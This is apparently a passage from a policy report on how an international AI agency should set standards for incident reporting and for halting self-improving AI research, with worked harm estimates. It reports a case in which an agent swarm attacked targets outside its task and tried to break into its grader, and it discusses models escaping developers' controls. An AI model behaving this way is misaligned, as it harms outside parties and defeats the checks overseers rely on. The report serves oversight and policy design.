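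Suppose the existing standard alone would prevent 40% of the harm from month 3, and the supplemented version 60% from month 6 (invented numbers again, with *h* and *H* as before). The harm would be 372 units with the standard alone and 276 with the additions, so the additions would be worth the three-month delay. If the agency took 12 months to write its own standard, that standard would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the harm to do better than the supplemented version. That would probably be hard to achieve, because much of the text would repeat what ISO/IEC 42001 already requires.

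In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, also call on the UN to develop a common baseline for safety from existing texts. These include the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and ISO and NIST standards.

The agency could also do nothing and rely on customers to demand certificates. In some industries, a few large buyers can force their suppliers to meet a standard. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies use AI models in so many industries that no small group of buyers has that much power. A binding reference would therefore add pressure to comply that the market may not supply.

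The agency should change its answer if certified developers have as many serious failures as uncertified ones. It should also reconsider if its list of additions keeps growing, as the IAEA's did when it compared ISO 9001 with the needs of nuclear plants. At some point a separate standard is easier to follow than a long list of additions. But if SC 42 adds the missing risks to the next edition of its standard, the agency could drop most of its supplement.

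### Serious-incident reporting

The agency should also refer and supplement here. It can cite the OECD's form and copy the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, but it has to write most of the binding text itself.

The difficult part is defining a serious incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so a definition based on deaths or financial losses would have excluded it. But Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

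It also matters when an incident happens. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora ask for reports of incidents "that arise after deployment", which could leave out those in testing. Lehane proposes a duty that covers development and evaluation. A company would have to notify the affected parties promptly if its model bypassed another organisation's security without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The duty would not cover a model that escapes controls inside its own developer's network, which may give an earlier warning. OpenAI is still working out which other incidents should count.

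An agency could start without a perfect definition of a serious incident, using a short list that it revises every year. The list would include break-ins like the ones Lehane describes, escapes inside the developer's own network, thefts of model weights, and deaths. A developer that is unsure whether an incident is serious should have to report it and let the agency decide. The agency should keep these reports confidential, because companies will otherwise leave out the technical details that make them useful.

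Reporting prevents little harm by itself. If it prevented 10% from month 3, the harm in the example would still be 543 units. But a better system arriving at month 36 would have to prevent about 2.4 times as much harm per month to justify the wait, since it would apply for only 24 months instead of 57. The single computer format that SC 42 is preparing is unlikely to make that much difference, and the agency can adopt it later. Early reports also help the people who draft other standards see what goes wrong in practice.

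If the agency's members had already passed laws with incompatible definitions, it would first have to negotiate a common one, perhaps using the short list as a temporary standard. If the companies' Standards Authority wrote a good definition, the agency could cite it after checking that it did not leave out incidents that embarrass the companies.

### A threshold for halting AI that improves itself

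No existing standard limits AI that improves itself, so the agency has nothing to refer to. It would need to set a threshold at which a developer must stop and specify what the developer must prove before continuing.

Anthropic's policy gives the most precise definition available. A developer reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a major cause. "Twice the rate" means two years' normal progress in one year. If developers usually gained a factor of 9 a year from more computing power and better algorithms, they would have to gain a factor of about 81 in a year to double the rate.

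If Anthropic reached this threshold, its policy would call for stronger arguments and precautions but would not oblige it to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company has dropped its earlier pledge to pause. An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Developers can withdraw rules they write for themselves, which is a good reason for governments to write this one.

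**How fast AI is automating AI research.** METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

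Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must speed up to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, so software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, it must increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra puts the increase currently needed at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks it already has.

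OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, although people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An agency that started an ordinary three-year procedure now would not finish by then.

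**Whether the acceleration will continue.** *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. The models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may be a temporary catch-up rather than the start of a runaway process. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, on this account, so the jump may come from two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused computing power.

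Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating, two questions that people often confuse. He now expects full automation much sooner than he did before. But he is less sure that progress would keep accelerating, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments even if AI supplies unlimited labour. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this objection but does not show that the shortage won't come later.

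**What the threshold should require.** The developer should have to prove that progress has not doubled, since it holds the evidence. Under this rule, METR's high estimate of 3 would stop the developer. If the agency instead had to prove that progress had doubled, METR's low estimate of 1.3 would let the developer continue.

Outsiders would also need to see that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative because the material could help other developers. An agency could let its assessors read such material and publish only their conclusions. The governments that signed the call published by Finland's president have already asked for evaluators with sufficient access, and Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

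A developer can cross a threshold before its models become dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The agency could therefore set two thresholds. At an increase of 1.5 times, for example, the developer would notify the agency, admit evaluators and submit its argument for safety. At 2 times, it would have to stop expanding automated research until the evaluators accepted the argument. Anthropic likewise suggests in its policy that earlier and simpler thresholds might be useful.

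To compare the routes, suppose the harm starts at 10 units a month and doubles every six months, and the agency looks only two years ahead. With no rule, the total is about 1,298 units. A temporary rule that prevents 40% of the harm from month 6 onward reduces the total to 814. The agency's own standard, which prevents 60% from month 12 onward, reduces it to 675. If the agency does both, the total is 606. A standard that arrives after three years prevents no harm within the two years.

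The agency should therefore issue a temporary standard and write the permanent limit itself, unless a trusted body agrees to write it. National institutes could develop the measurements, and they should develop several because a company could improve its numbers on any single one. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users, so the average depends heavily on which tasks a company counts.

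These figures assume that the rule applies to the right developers. Anthropic's policy warns that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. That would make *e* negative in the formula. Duties to report and to admit evaluators could apply immediately, since they don't require a company to stop. The duty to halt should probably start only when it covers all developers close to the frontier, and the founders should list those developers in advance so that a minor company can't delay the rule by staying out.

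The means to meet this condition don't exist yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Amodei wants frontier AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says he is not proposing to halt training.

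If the catch-up explanation proved correct, or computing power became a bottleneck, the agency would have time to commission the whole standard from another body. If progress kept compounding, even a year of drafting would be too long. Cotra points out that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, the agency would have to rely mainly on the temporary rule. If the United States adopted a binding threshold of its own, the agency might be able to refer to it.

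### Signs that the agency chose the wrong route

When the agency chooses a route, it should write down the *t* and *e* it expects so that it can check them later. It can often see a mistake about *t* early, and sooner than a mistake about *e*. For example, if the agency expects its own standard to apply in month 12 but has no complete draft by month 8, it should immediately consider a temporary standard.

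| Route taken | Sign of a mistake | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | Certified developers have as many serious incidents as uncertified ones | Add requirements, or stop relying on the certificate |
| Refer and supplement | The agency's additions and interpretations are longer than the text they supplement | Write an own standard |
| Temporary standard | Members renew it a second time without any trial results, or exceptions cover most of the activity | Give the commission to another body |
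| Own standard | The agency misses its review date, or another body publishes a better text | Refer to the other text |
| Wait | Incidents occur that the current draft would have prevented | Put part of the draft into a temporary standard |

The number of reported incidents can be misleading. It will probably rise in the first year of compulsory reporting, even if developers are becoming more careful, because they will report events they used to keep to themselves. The agency can learn more by comparing models subject to the rule with similar models that aren't, and by dividing each model's number of incidents by how much people use it.

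A year without a disaster is also weak evidence that a standard prevents rare ones. If a disaster would happen about once every 20 years without the standard, any given year has about a 95% chance of passing without a disaster even if the standard does nothing. For such hazards, the agency has to rely on near misses, test attacks and surprise inspections.
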